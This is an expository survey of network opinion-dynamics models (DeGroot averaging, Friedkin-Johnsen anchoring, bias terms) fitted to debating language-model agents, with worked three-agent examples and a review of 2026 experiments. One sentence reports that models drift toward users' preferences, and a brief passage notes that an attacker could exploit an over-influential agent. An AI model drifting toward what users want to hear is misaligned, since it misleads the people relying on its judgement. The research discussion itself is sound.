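# Network opinion-dynamics models of debating language-model agents

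## Debating agents as a network of changing opinions

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how views in a group change as its members influence one another. Its models represent each member's view as a number and use a rule to compute the next set of numbers from the current one. Sociologists and statisticians wrote these rules for people, but since 2023 researchers have also built groups out of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several instances of a model, known as agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Most of the direct tests of whether the rules also describe these groups date from 2026. Agents often converge in these tests, but the findings differ on why they converge, where the group ends up and how much it matters who reads whom.

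### How a debate runs

The historical starting point is a protocol that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent is a copy of a language model and first answers the question alone. The program that runs the debate then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt, along with a request for an updated response. It repeats this step with the new answers for as many rounds as the experimenter wants. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds because every extra reply takes computing time.

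One of their examples asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, one agent answered 225 and another answered 595, which is correct. After they read each other's solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560 and the second kept its answer. After one more exchange, both answered 595.

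Du and colleagues saw debate as a way to get better answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 77% for a single agent to 85% for three debating agents, although a majority vote among agents that never read one another's answers reached 81%. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting and debate on seven benchmarks and found that voting accounts for most of the gain. With five agents running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% correct and the best variant of debate averaged 73.8%. Opinion dynamics deals only with how opinions change during a debate, not with whether the debate improves answers.

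Choi and colleagues also generalize the protocol by placing the agents on a graph. In each round, every agent receives the question along with its own previous answer and those of its neighbours, and all agents revise simultaneously. If every agent is connected to every other, this is the 2023 protocol. Other designs show each agent only some of the answers, or route all of them through a central agent. In looser arrangements, closer to social media, agents post one at a time and read a sample of earlier posts, so a "round" is a period of time rather than a turn.

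### Opinions, the network and the weights

The number x_i(t) represents agent i's opinion after round t, such as its support for a proposal on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly for). The list x(0) contains the agents' opinions before they read what the others wrote. If a question has several possible answers, each opinion is instead a list of probabilities, one for each answer, that sum to one.

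The communication network is a graph that records whose messages each agent reads. Its links can be one-way, so agent 1 may read agent 2 while agent 2 does not read agent 1. The models use a separate weight matrix, W, to record how much the messages count. W is a table with one row per agent, and row i holds the shares of influence that agent i gives to itself and to the agents it reads. No share is negative, the shares in a row sum to one, and the share is zero for any agent that i does not read. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, compare the row to a finite resource that an agent divides between itself and others.

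The share of weight an agent gives its own opinion represents its resistance to persuasion. Du and colleagues adjusted something similar through prompt wording alone, and found that prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates.

The running example is a group of three agents debating a proposal. Agent 1 strongly supports it, agent 2 opposes it and agent 3 leans against it. Agent 2 reads both other agents, while agents 1 and 3 read only agent 2.

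| | Starting opinion | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Opinion after one round of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Agent 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The three middle columns are the weight matrix W. Each entry in the last column is the sum of that agent's weights, each multiplied by the opinion it applies to. For agent 1, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In matrix notation, the last column is W x(0).

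Agent 3's opinion falls in this round, even though agent 1's is much higher, because agent 3 reads only agent 2. In the next round agent 3's opinion rises to 0.344, because agent 1 has pulled agent 2's opinion up. An opinion thus reaches agents who never read its holder, with a delay of one round for every link in between.

Such a process can end in consensus, clusters or polarization. In consensus, all agents share one opinion. Clusters are separate groups whose members agree with each other. Polarization is the narrower case in which two opposed groups are at the extremes of the scale or moving toward them. A debate that settles with two agents at 0.4 and one at 0.6 has produced clusters, but few people would call it polarized.

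The main theoretical question of the field is which assumptions lead to which outcome, and Hegselmann and Krause (2002) put it in almost those terms in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*. The question goes back at least to the psychologist Robert Abelson, who noticed that a very broad class of models always ends in agreement and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community split in two, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) recount in the second part of their tutorial.

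The convex hull of a set of opinions is the set of all their weighted averages. For the three agents, it is the interval from 0.2 to 0.9. When opinions are lists of probabilities, the hull is a region, typically a triangle for three agents choosing among three possible answers. Agents who only average can never leave the hull of their starting opinions, so the three agents stay between 0.2 and 0.9 however long they talk and whatever W is. In a real debate, an opinion outside the starting range is therefore evidence against pure averaging, unless the measurement is at fault.

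### The combined update rule

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, work with a rule that contains several older models as special cases. In the symbols above it reads:

x(t+1) = c W x(t) + a x(0) + β b, with c + a + β = 1

An agent's next opinion is therefore a weighted average of three opinions. The first, with weight c, is the average of the opinions the agent has just read, including its own last one. The second, with the initial-opinion weight a, is the agent's opinion before the debate. The third, with the bias weight β, is a fixed opinion b, the bias term, which represents a position the underlying language model drifts toward regardless of what the agent initially thought or reads. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

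Suppose that c = 0.7, a = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and that the model is biased towards the proposal, with b = 0.8. Agent 3's next opinion is then 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.424, so it rises, whereas averaging alone would have lowered it to 0.32. The bias term can also move a group that already agrees. If all three agents began at 0.4, averaging and loyalty to first opinions would keep them there, but with these weights they would all move to 0.48 after one round, outside the hull of their starting opinions.

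The classical models differ in what they keep of this rule:

- DeGroot averaging assumes that agents only average the opinions they read with their own, so that a and β are both zero.
- Friedkin-Johnsen anchoring assumes that agents average in the same way but that each also feels a permanent pull back to its own starting opinion, so that a is above zero and β is zero.
- The Hegselmann-Krause model assumes that an agent averages only those opinions that lie within a fixed distance of its own, the confidence threshold ε, and ignores the rest.

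DeGroot's 1974 model is close to the setting of debating agents, since it describes a panel of experts who each have a probability distribution over the outcomes of an experiment and want to arrive at a common one. The Hegselmann-Krause model differs from the other two because no choice of a and β produces it. In this model, W changes from round to round as opinions move closer together or further apart. With ε = 0.3, agent 2 in the example would listen to agent 3, which is 0.2 away, and disregard agent 1, which is 0.7 away, even though it reads both agents' messages.

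In a looser form of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent has its own degree of anchoring, and the anchor need not be the agent's first answer. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to language-model agents and lets the anchor represent the agent's training, its instructions or a mixture of them. An anchor defined this broadly can absorb the bias term, since a x(0) + β b is a single pull, of strength a + β, toward a point between x(0) and b. Two papers may therefore reach opposite conclusions about "Friedkin-Johnsen" while describing fairly similar behaviour.

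### What the equations could be good for, and why they might fail

An equation is useful in practice because solving it takes much less computation than running a debate. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let 20 agents talk for 80 rounds, for a total of 1,600 replies in a single run. If each of 20 agents reads all the others, the group reads 380 messages a round, compared with 40 on a ring, where each agent reads two neighbours.

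A designer who could calculate how fast a network reaches agreement would know how many rounds to run and which links to leave out. Yazici and colleagues list finding the number of rounds needed under a cost constraint as one use of their results. A fitted model might also forecast the group's final position before the debate starts. Its weights show how much each agent's opinion affects the group, so they can reveal an agent with too much influence, which is a security concern if an attacker may control one member.

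A rule of this kind may not fit, however, because the agents exchange text, not numbers, and a fixed weight ignores how good an argument is. In the treasure-chest debate, the agent that went from 225 to 560 had redone the sum. It adopted the other agent's figure for the rubies and made a new mistake with the emeralds, and the result happened to fall between its first answer and the other agent's 595. An observer who saw only the numbers would conclude that it gave its peer a weight of 0.9, because it covered about nine tenths of the distance. A linear rule can still summarize many such revisions well, but experiments have to establish whether it does.

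The second difficulty is that copies of one model have all had the same training and may well enter a discussion leaning the same way, whereas people's prior views vary. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that language models converge unnaturally strongly and drift systematically, often towards the user's preferences or the dominant view in the context.

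Yazici and colleagues told each agent in its first prompt to be for, neutral or against, and Probine and colleagues assigned one of five stances in the same way. The starting opinions x(0) in such experiments are therefore assigned roles. If an agent later abandons its role, its neighbours may have influenced it, or it may be returning to the answer the model would have given without the assigned role. DeGroot averaging has no term for the second effect.

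Research on these systems also mixes two aims. One is to describe groups of agents, because they are coming into use and their collective behaviour has consequences. The other is to use agents to imitate people, as a cheap substitute for experiments on human groups. Yazici and colleagues mention both among their motives. The two aims need different evidence. A description of agents is good if the equation predicts what agents do, but an imitation of people is good only if the agents behave as people would, which fitting the equation to agent data cannot show. A strong bias term, for example, would spoil a simulated electorate but can simply be estimated when describing agents. The concern here is with description. Probine and colleagues, whose equations are also about agents alone, caution against substituting language-model populations for human ones without independent validation.

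## Turning conversations into numbers and fitting a model

An update rule needs a number for every agent after every round, but most debates produce only text. Researchers therefore choose a readout, a procedure that turns what an agent wrote into a numerical opinion x_i(t). They then estimate the weights that best reproduce these numbers. Either step can introduce spurious effects or hide real ones.

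### Scoring text after the debate

Yazici and colleagues ran their agents on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and prompted a second model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, to score each message with a whole number from -3 (against) to 3 (for). They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. This method works on free text about any topic and captures the stance a reader would infer from the message. However, the scores are coarse, with neighbouring values 0.17 apart, and similar messages may get different scores. To reduce this noise, the researchers used each agent's average score over the last ten rounds as its final opinion.

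A scorer may also be slanted. Suppose it rates every message 0.1 too high. If the starting opinions come from the same scorer, the estimated weights do not change, because every opinion in the combined update rule rises by 0.1 and the weights sum to one. The bias term b does rise, so agents that settle at neutral appear to favour the proposal. An uneven slant is more harmful. Suppose the scorer gives 0.3 to messages that deserve 0, and the researcher takes the starting opinions from the assigned roles. An agent that opposes the proposal throughout then appears to jump from 0 to 0.3 in the first round, and the jump is mistaken for peer influence or a bias in the model. Human ratings of a sample of messages would expose such a slant, but Yazici and colleagues report no such check.

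Probine and colleagues measured opinions by comparing embeddings instead of relying on a scorer's judgement. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network called a sentence transformer produces from a text. Their sentence transformer gives similar embeddings to texts that take similar stances. They embedded each post and two reference texts, one stating the claim and one denying it. The opinion is the post's similarity to the first text minus its similarity to the second, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

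This gives each text a continuous score that is the same every time, but the scale has no natural unit. When Probine and colleagues reworded the reference texts, the scores mainly stretched or compressed, which leaves the weights unchanged for the same reason that a uniform shift does. They also rated 100 climate posts written by Llama agents and found that their own ratings correlated moderately with the scores. The method identified strong agreement well but was noisier on sceptical posts.

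Until an agent posts, its recorded opinion is the score of its instructions, a sentence such as "I am a social media user who is skeptical of the statement". Its first post is a different kind of text, so part of the first recorded change in opinion may reflect the change in text. If most agents shift the same way, the shift looks like a common bias. Probine and colleagues warn that their bias term may partly reflect how opinions are measured.

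### Asking the agents for numbers

Agents can also state their opinions as numbers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three agents a set of symptoms and asked each for the five most likely diseases out of 42, with probabilities that sum to one. A program matches the names to the 42 labels and rescales the probabilities. The result shows how an agent divides its confidence among rival answers, which a single for-or-against score cannot show. Neighbouring agents read the same figures, so the measured opinion is part of what the agents exchange.

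A written probability is generated text, and it varies from one run to the next. A model that writes 0.40 for a disease might not choose that disease 40% of the time. Because each list is limited to five diseases, the probability of a disease that slips from fifth place to sixth drops abruptly to zero. The prompt also contained a sample answer with probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.08, and agents that copied its pattern would look more alike than they are.

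Dhayalkar, in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks for a two-digit percentage but does not use the percentage that the model would print. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit), so the probability p(k) of each answer k from 00 to 99 can be computed directly. The opinion is the expected value:

x_i = (1/99) × Σ k p(k)

A model that gives 70 a probability of 0.6 and 80 a probability of 0.4 has an opinion of 74/99, or about 0.75. The method does not use sampling, and repeated measurements agree to within 0.005. For the Llama and Mistral models, which needed a slightly different calculation, the result correlates with the written number at 0.90 and 0.87. The method needs token probabilities, which the companies behind the largest models often do not fully provide. The agents also exchange only estimates, without arguments, so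 the experiment cannot test how a good argument would affect their opinions.

An expected value doesn't show how the probability is spread. A model that splits its probability equally between 20 and 80 has the same expected value as one that puts it all on 50, but a peer's message may affect the two differently. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, therefore also record the Shannon entropy of the answers, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

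Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, give each agent a starting position from 0 to 6 and let two neighbours debate. They don't measure opinions again, but update them from the agents' replies. The program moves an agent one step toward the other's position if it replies ACCEPT and one step away if it replies REJECT. Any other reply leaves it in place. This avoids scoring noise, but the rule builds in both attraction and repulsion. An agent that rejects an argument as weak is recorded as moving away, even if it would have repeated its old position when asked. Evidence of repulsion from such a simulation is therefore partly a product of the update rule. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) takes the opposite approach and fits classical models to what it calls "theory-free measurements".

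### How the protocol alters the fit

The effects of instructions that agents receive during the debate can be mistaken for properties of the model. Before every post, Probine and colleagues repeated the agent's assigned stance, which the prompt called its "stable perspective", and added its recent justifications. This should strengthen anchoring and weaken the influence of neighbours, and they acknowledge that their estimates may depend on it.

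Yazici and colleagues assigned the stance once, at the start, but repeated an instruction about trust after every round. They told self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and others' opinions 0.20, and open-minded agents to use 0.60 and 0.40, so these agents were instructed to average. When the researchers removed the numbers from the prompts, about twice as much disagreement remained at the end.

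The fit also depends on when agents update their opinions. DeGroot averaging assumes that all agents revise at once after reading one another's latest opinions. Yazici and colleagues ran their debates this way, as did Pokharel and Dantu. In the simulations of Probine and colleagues, agents post one at a time in random order, each after reading up to ten earlier posts drawn at random from its neighbours. Some of those posts may be old, but the fitted equation uses the neighbours' current opinions, which can make neighbours look less influential than they were.

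Probine and colleagues divided this stream into equal time intervals, treated each interval as a round, and used each agent's last post in it. An agent that did not post kept its previous value. Suppose an agent gives itself a weight of 0.6 whenever it posts, but posts in only half of the intervals. In the other half, its recorded opinion does not change, as if the weight were 1, so its average self-weight is 0.8. They therefore treat the size of the self-weight as an artefact of the time scale.

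Cau and colleagues pair every agent with a random neighbour in each iteration. An agent can also be in other agents' debates, and it starts each debate from the position it held at the beginning of the iteration. Their published algorithm writes the results one after another, so a later result replaces an earlier one. If an agent changes its position in one debate but not in the next, the change is lost.

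Such choices affect the estimates, so different results in two studies may not reflect a difference between their language models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* requires a matched protocol, in which only the model varies, before attributing the dynamics to the model.

### Least squares

The usual way to fit the combined update rule is to choose the weights that make its one-step errors as small as possible. The researcher takes the observed opinions after round t, computes what the rule predicts for round t+1, and subtracts the prediction from what the agents actually did. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared errors over all agents, rounds and runs:

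Σ ‖x(t+1) − [c W x(t) + a x(0) + β b]‖²

Pokharel and Dantu instead predict the change x(t+1) − x(t). This does not affect the estimates, because subtracting the known x(t) from both the observation and the prediction leaves every error unchanged.

The sum contains products of unknowns, c times W and β times b, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Probine and colleagues avoid this by treating each product as a single unknown. The prediction is then a weighted sum of observed numbers, and the conditions on the weights (none negative, total one) are also linear. This makes the problem convex, which means its error surface is bowl-shaped and any minimum the solver finds is the best there is. They then divide to recover the original parameters.

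The trick fails if the weights depend on the distance between two opinions. Probine and colleagues also test a version in which agent i's weight on agent j is proportional to exp(−γ|x_i − x_j|), so a larger γ gives like-minded neighbours more weight. Because γ is inside the exponential, they try many values, solve the convex problem for each and keep the best. One can search for the confidence threshold ε of the Hegselmann-Krause model the same way.

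The number of unknowns depends mostly on W. For 30 agents, a full matrix can have 900 entries. In their main analysis, Probine and colleagues estimate only how much weight an agent gives itself and how much it gives its neighbours in total, split equally among them. This assumes the network fixes the relative weights, but the result can be applied to another network.

### What the data cannot separate

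A parameter is identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. The bias weight β and the bias term b are difficult to identify separately. If an agent reads nobody and has no pull toward its first opinion, its opinion x changes by β(b − x), which equals βb − βx. The fit estimates the product βb as one number, so separating β from b requires estimating β from the −βx term, which describes how the pull weakens as x approaches b.

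If the agent's opinion hardly varies, β and b can't be estimated separately. A move from 0.4 to 0.48 is consistent with β = 0.2 and b = 0.8, and also with β = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Telling these pairs apart requires an observation that starts from a different opinion. At 0.7, the first pair predicts a rise to 0.72 and the second a fall to 0.66.

A small β also makes b sensitive to estimation error, because b is the estimated product divided by β. If the product is 0.016, a β of 0.02 gives a b of 0.8, while a β of 0.04 gives 0.4. Pokharel and Dantu give each agent its own bias term. They state that one of their runs alone identifies only the product, and they combine several runs to recover the position. Each run has only five changes per agent. Depending on the language model, the confidence interval for an agent's bias weight included zero in 46% to 87% of cases.

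In the first round, an agent's current opinion and its starting opinion are the same number, so the fit cannot distinguish the initial-opinion weight a from the agent's weight on itself. Distinguishing them requires later rounds, so very short debates contain little information about anchoring. Anchoring is also hard to distinguish from bias if all agents start close to b. Assigned stances help because they spread out the starting opinions, although they also introduce artificial roles.

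### Testing a fitted model

A rule with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the data it was fitted to, whether or not it is right. When Probine and colleagues estimated a full weight matrix for Llama agents discussing climate change, the error on the fitted runs fell by about 3%, but the error in the group's average opinion on held-out runs, which were not used for fitting, rose by about a quarter.

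The difficulty of such a test depends on which data the researcher holds out. For each model and topic, Probine and colleagues fitted parameters to 24 runs and predicted eight others, each with its own network and starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu fitted parameters to two debates about a set of symptoms and predicted a third about the same set. Neither test shows whether the parameters carry over to a new question.

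A prediction can also cover one step or a whole debate. For a one-step prediction, the researcher gives the rule the agents' real opinions after each round and asks only for the next ones. For a whole-trajectory prediction, the rule gets the starting opinions and must then work from its own output. One-step scores can flatter a useless rule, as three agents that slowly converge show:

| | Opinion now | After one round | After ten rounds | Prediction of "nothing changes" |
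|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A common score is R², which equals 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. After one round, the rule "next opinion equals present opinion" has an R² of 0.99, because the agents' opinions differ from one another far more than any of them changes. After ten rounds the agents agree completely, but the rule still predicts their original disagreement.

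Pokharel and Dantu therefore compute R² on the changes, where the same rule scores 0 in this example. The two scores can differ widely on real data. For Llama agents diagnosing COVID, their fitted model scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the opinions in each held-out run, but 0.22, 0.18 and −0.76 on the changes. A negative score means that guessing the average change would have been more accurate. In their main comparison, they report 0.81 on changes for the same disease and do not explain the discrepancy, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two scores than of how well the model performs.

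Small errors in the same direction add up over a trajectory. If a rule's prediction is 0.02 too high in each round and nothing corrects the error, it is 0.16 too high after eight rounds. Dhayalkar found this kind of discrepancy with DeGroot averaging, which approximated single steps reasonably well but mispredicted the group's final opinions.

Measures of the whole group can also miss errors about individual agents. Probine and colleagues compare the predicted and observed means and variances. They also compute the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted opinions would have to move to match the observed distribution. None of these measures depends on which agent holds which opinion, so if a model predicts 0.2 for one agent and 0.8 for another, and the reverse happens, all three errors are zero.

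Predicting the agents' opinions accurately does not show that the agents influenced one another. Suppose two agents start at 0.9 and 0.2, never read a message, and drift toward b = 0.8 with β = 0.2. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth each round, from 0.7 to about 0.08 after ten rounds, which looks like consensus. A no-interaction baseline tests for this. It keeps the pulls toward b and the starting opinion but replaces W with the identity matrix, so each agent gives weight only to its own current opinion, not to other agents' opinions. A network model has to predict better than this baseline before its accuracy counts as evidence of influence. In experiments by Probine and colleagues, it was difficult to predict better than the baseline.

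Cau and colleagues instead shuffle the opinions recorded after each debate across all the debates 1,000 times, and keep only the patterns of change that rarely arise by chance. This tests whether an agent's change in opinion is related to the positions the two agents held beforehand, without assuming any equation.

A fitted baseline can predict well even when agents influence each other, because its parameters come from agents that read messages. If those messages mostly pushed in one direction, the fitted value of b can include their effect. Dhayalkar's experiment avoids this problem with a control in which the prompt asks the model to reconsider its estimate without showing it any peer's message, so any change must come from the model and the request itself.

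## DeGroot averaging and the consensus it predicts

The combined update rule reduces to DeGroot averaging when a and β are both zero. Only the weight matrix remains, and each round applies it again:

x(t+1) = W x(t), and therefore x(t) = Wᵗ x(0)

Here Wᵗ is the product of t copies of W. The weights and the starting opinions determine whether the agents agree, on what, and how quickly. In experiments with language-model agents, DeGroot averaging has predicted the speed of convergence much more accurately than the final opinions.

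### When averaging ends in agreement

Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives two conditions that together guarantee consensus. The network must be strongly connected, meaning every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. It must also be aperiodic, meaning the lengths of its loops have no common divisor greater than one. An agent that gives its own opinion some weight forms a loop of length one, so a strongly connected network is aperiodic if it has at least one such agent.

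Without these conditions, disagreement can last forever. If two agents start at 0.9 and 0.2 and each adopts the other's opinion, they will swap the two numbers in every round. Two groups that never read each other will each settle on their own opinion.

When both conditions hold, the range of opinions must shrink. An average of opinions cannot fall outside their range, so the range never widens. Each agent's opinion also eventually influences every other agent's, so those at the extremes must moderate within a limited number of rounds.

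A group can also reach agreement without being strongly connected. If agent 1 in the running example read nobody and stayed at 0.9, agents 2 and 3 would still converge on 0.9, whatever opinions they started with.

Most debate protocols meet both conditions, because each agent sees its own last answer and the links connect the whole group. DeGroot averaging therefore nearly always predicts agreement, but so does a model with a shared bias term. The end point and speed of convergence are stricter tests of DeGroot averaging than agreement alone.

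### Influence and the end point

The opinion on which the group settles is a weighted average of the starting opinions:

consensus = π₁ x₁(0) + π₂ x₂(0) + … + πₙ xₙ(0)

The weight πᵢ is agent i's influence. The influences sum to one, and each agent's influence is the sum of the influences of its readers (the agents that give it weight), each multiplied by the weight that reader gives it. This makes π the left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1. Golub points out that an agent with very few readers can be highly influential, since a single link from an influential reader may be enough.

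In the running example, the influences are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Agent 2's influence is the sum of the weights it receives, 0.4 from each outer agent and 0.6 from itself, each multiplied by the influence of the agent that gives it: 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2. The predicted consensus is 0.9/4 + 0.2/2 + 0.4/4 = 0.425. This is lower than the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.5, because agent 2 opposes the proposal and counts twice as much as either of the others.

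| | Influence | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/4 | 0.900 | 0.620 | 0.524 | 0.481 | 0.445 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.425 |
| Agent 3 | 1/4 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.406 |
| Influence-weighted average | | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The last row shows why the formula works. Each round of averaging can change the agents' opinions but leaves their influence-weighted average unchanged, because π W = π. Once all the agents hold the same opinion, that opinion must equal this average.

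An agent gains influence by giving more weight to its own opinion and less to the others'. If agent 1 raised its self-weight from 0.6 to 0.8 and the other agents kept their weights, the influences would become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the consensus would move from 0.425, slightly against the proposal, to 0.52, slightly in favour.

### How fast disagreement shrinks

An eigenvalue of W is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to complete agreement, which averaging leaves alone. The eigenvalue 0.6 belongs to a disagreement between the two outer agents, and 0.2 to a disagreement between agent 2 and the other two. The starting opinions mix all these patterns, and the opinions after t rounds are:

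- Agent 1: 0.425 + 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.225 × 0.2ᵗ
- Agent 2: 0.425 − 0.225 × 0.2ᵗ
- Agent 3: 0.425 − 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.225 × 0.2ᵗ

The terms in 0.2ᵗ vanish quickly. The gap between agents 1 and 3 shrinks more slowly, from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.18, because their opinions reach each other only through agent 2. In the long run, disagreement therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.6 a round. This is the second eigenvalue, ρ, and it gives the halving time:

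halving time = ln 2 / (−ln ρ)

For ρ = 0.6, the halving time is about 1.4 rounds. If every agent halved the weight it gives to others, ρ would rise to 0.8 and the halving time to 3.1 rounds, but the group would still settle at 0.425. If all the agents used the same row of weights, they would compute the same average and agree after one round.

The formula describes long-run convergence, so opinions can converge faster in the first few rounds. In the example, the standard deviation of the three opinions, a measure of their spread around the mean, falls by more than half in the first round, from 0.29 to 0.13, because the disagreement between agent 2 and the others disappears almost at once.

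### Twenty agents over eighty rounds

Yazici and colleagues tested these predictions in their 80-round debates among 20 Gemini agents. The topics were Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting (breaking off contact without explanation), the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and remote work. For each run, they randomly chose the topic and each agent's stance and character (self-confident or open-minded).

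The network also varied. In 92% of cases it was a random graph, in which each possible one-way link exists with the same probability p, and otherwise it was a complete network or a ring. For most of the random graphs, p was between 0.15 and 0.35. At p = 0.25, an agent reads about five of the other 19 on average. The lower limit comes from graph theory. A large random graph with n agents is very likely to be connected if p exceeds ln n / n, which is 0.15 for 20 agents.

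The agents usually came close to agreement. In 50 runs on Bitcoin, the average standard deviation of their opinions started at about 0.4, the value for equal numbers of agents at 0, 0.5 and 1, and levelled off near 0.1. An exponential curve fits this decline with an R² of 0.965. Over all 315 runs in the main experiment, where the prompts stated the trust weights, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083, half the distance between neighbouring scores.

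Exponential decay is consistent with DeGroot averaging, but any process that removes a fixed share of the disagreement in each round also produces it. A stricter test is whether the rate depends on W as the formula predicts. Yazici and colleagues ran about 110 further debates in which the self-confident agents' self-weight varied between 65% and 90%, which gave a wider spread of ρ values. They counted the rounds until the standard deviation had fallen to half its starting value, averaged the counts for runs with similar ρ, and plotted the averages against the theoretical curve. They judged the match close. Debates on random graphs with more links also converged faster and ended with less disagreement, as the theory predicts.

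The match is good evidence that the weights and links affected the speed, although the researchers give no statistic for the fit. Their measure also differs from the formula in two ways that may partly cancel. Patterns of disagreement that die out quickly shorten the first halving, as in the three-agent example, while the disagreement that remains lengthens it. If the standard deviation is falling from 0.4 toward 0.1 instead of zero, it must cover two thirds of the distance, rather than half, to reach 0.2.

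Yazici and colleagues computed the predicted end point of each run, the influence-weighted average, and found that it matched the agents' final opinions poorly. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they sorted opinions into "for", "neutral" and "against", the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only "for" and "against", it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

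The random starting stances partly explain these figures. With 20 agents divided evenly on average among the three stances, the influence-weighted average is usually close to neutral. If all the agents had equal influence, its standard deviation from run to run would be about 0.09. DeGroot averaging therefore predicted a group near 0.5 almost every time, and an error of 0.32 implies that many groups ended well to one side of neutral.

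Starting most agents on the same side gives a stronger test of the predicted consensus, because averaging then predicts an end point away from neutral. In 150 runs on Bitcoin and veganism, Yazici and colleagues gave a large majority of the agents the same stance, for or against. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism the asymmetry ran the other way, toward approval. Pure averaging cannot produce this asymmetry, because it treats both ends of the scale alike.

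The researchers conclude that the final opinion depends little on the starting opinions and instead depends on the topic and the model's own leanings. The Bitcoin runs support the claim about leanings more clearly than the claim about starting opinions, because a group that starts against the topic and stays against it is not evidence that its starting opinions mattered little. The researchers report a similar bias in other models but give no figures. The speed of convergence can stay about the same despite such a bias, because a pull that moves all the agents in the same direction changes the group's average more than the gaps between its members.

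### When averaging pools information well

Bitcoin and veganism are matters of opinion, so we cannot tell from these runs whether a group gets closer to the truth. Golub addresses that question in the classical theory, under the strong assumptions that agents' starting opinions are independent, noisy estimates of the same quantity and that each is correct on average. As the group grows, its consensus converges on the true value if and only if the largest influence of any agent shrinks toward zero.

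Errors average out less when influence is concentrated in a few agents. If each estimate has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ² × (π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²). With equal influence this is σ²/n, which becomes negligible in a large group. If the running example grows to 100 outer agents, each giving agent 2 a weight of 0.4 while agent 2 divides its own 0.4 among them, agent 2 still has an influence of 1/2. The variance therefore never falls below σ²/4, however many agents join. A small group can also keep the variance from becoming negligible if it retains substantial influence over everyone else.

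Estimates from copies of one language model may not be independent, even when the copies have equal influence. Averaging does not remove an error that all the copies share. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging cannot reduce the variance below half that of a single estimate.

Averaging reduces the scatter of the estimates but not their average error. If every starting estimate has the same expected value, the estimates keep that expected value in every round. This also holds in debates where agents choose from a list of answers.

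### Debates over a fixed set of answers

Choi and colleagues model this kind of debate by giving each agent a running count for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for each answer it reads, including its own. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and adding to them is a Bayesian update.

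Suppose three identical agents all read one another, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6, which is also its probability of answering correctly. If all three answer correctly, the counts become 6 and 2, and the belief rises to 0.75. If all three are wrong, the counts become 3 and 5, and the belief falls to 0.375. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the expected belief after the round is unchanged at (3 + 1.8) / 8 = 0.6.

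A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if, in every round, that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Under this condition, an individual debate can still make a right answer more or less likely, but debate does not raise the expected probability of one.

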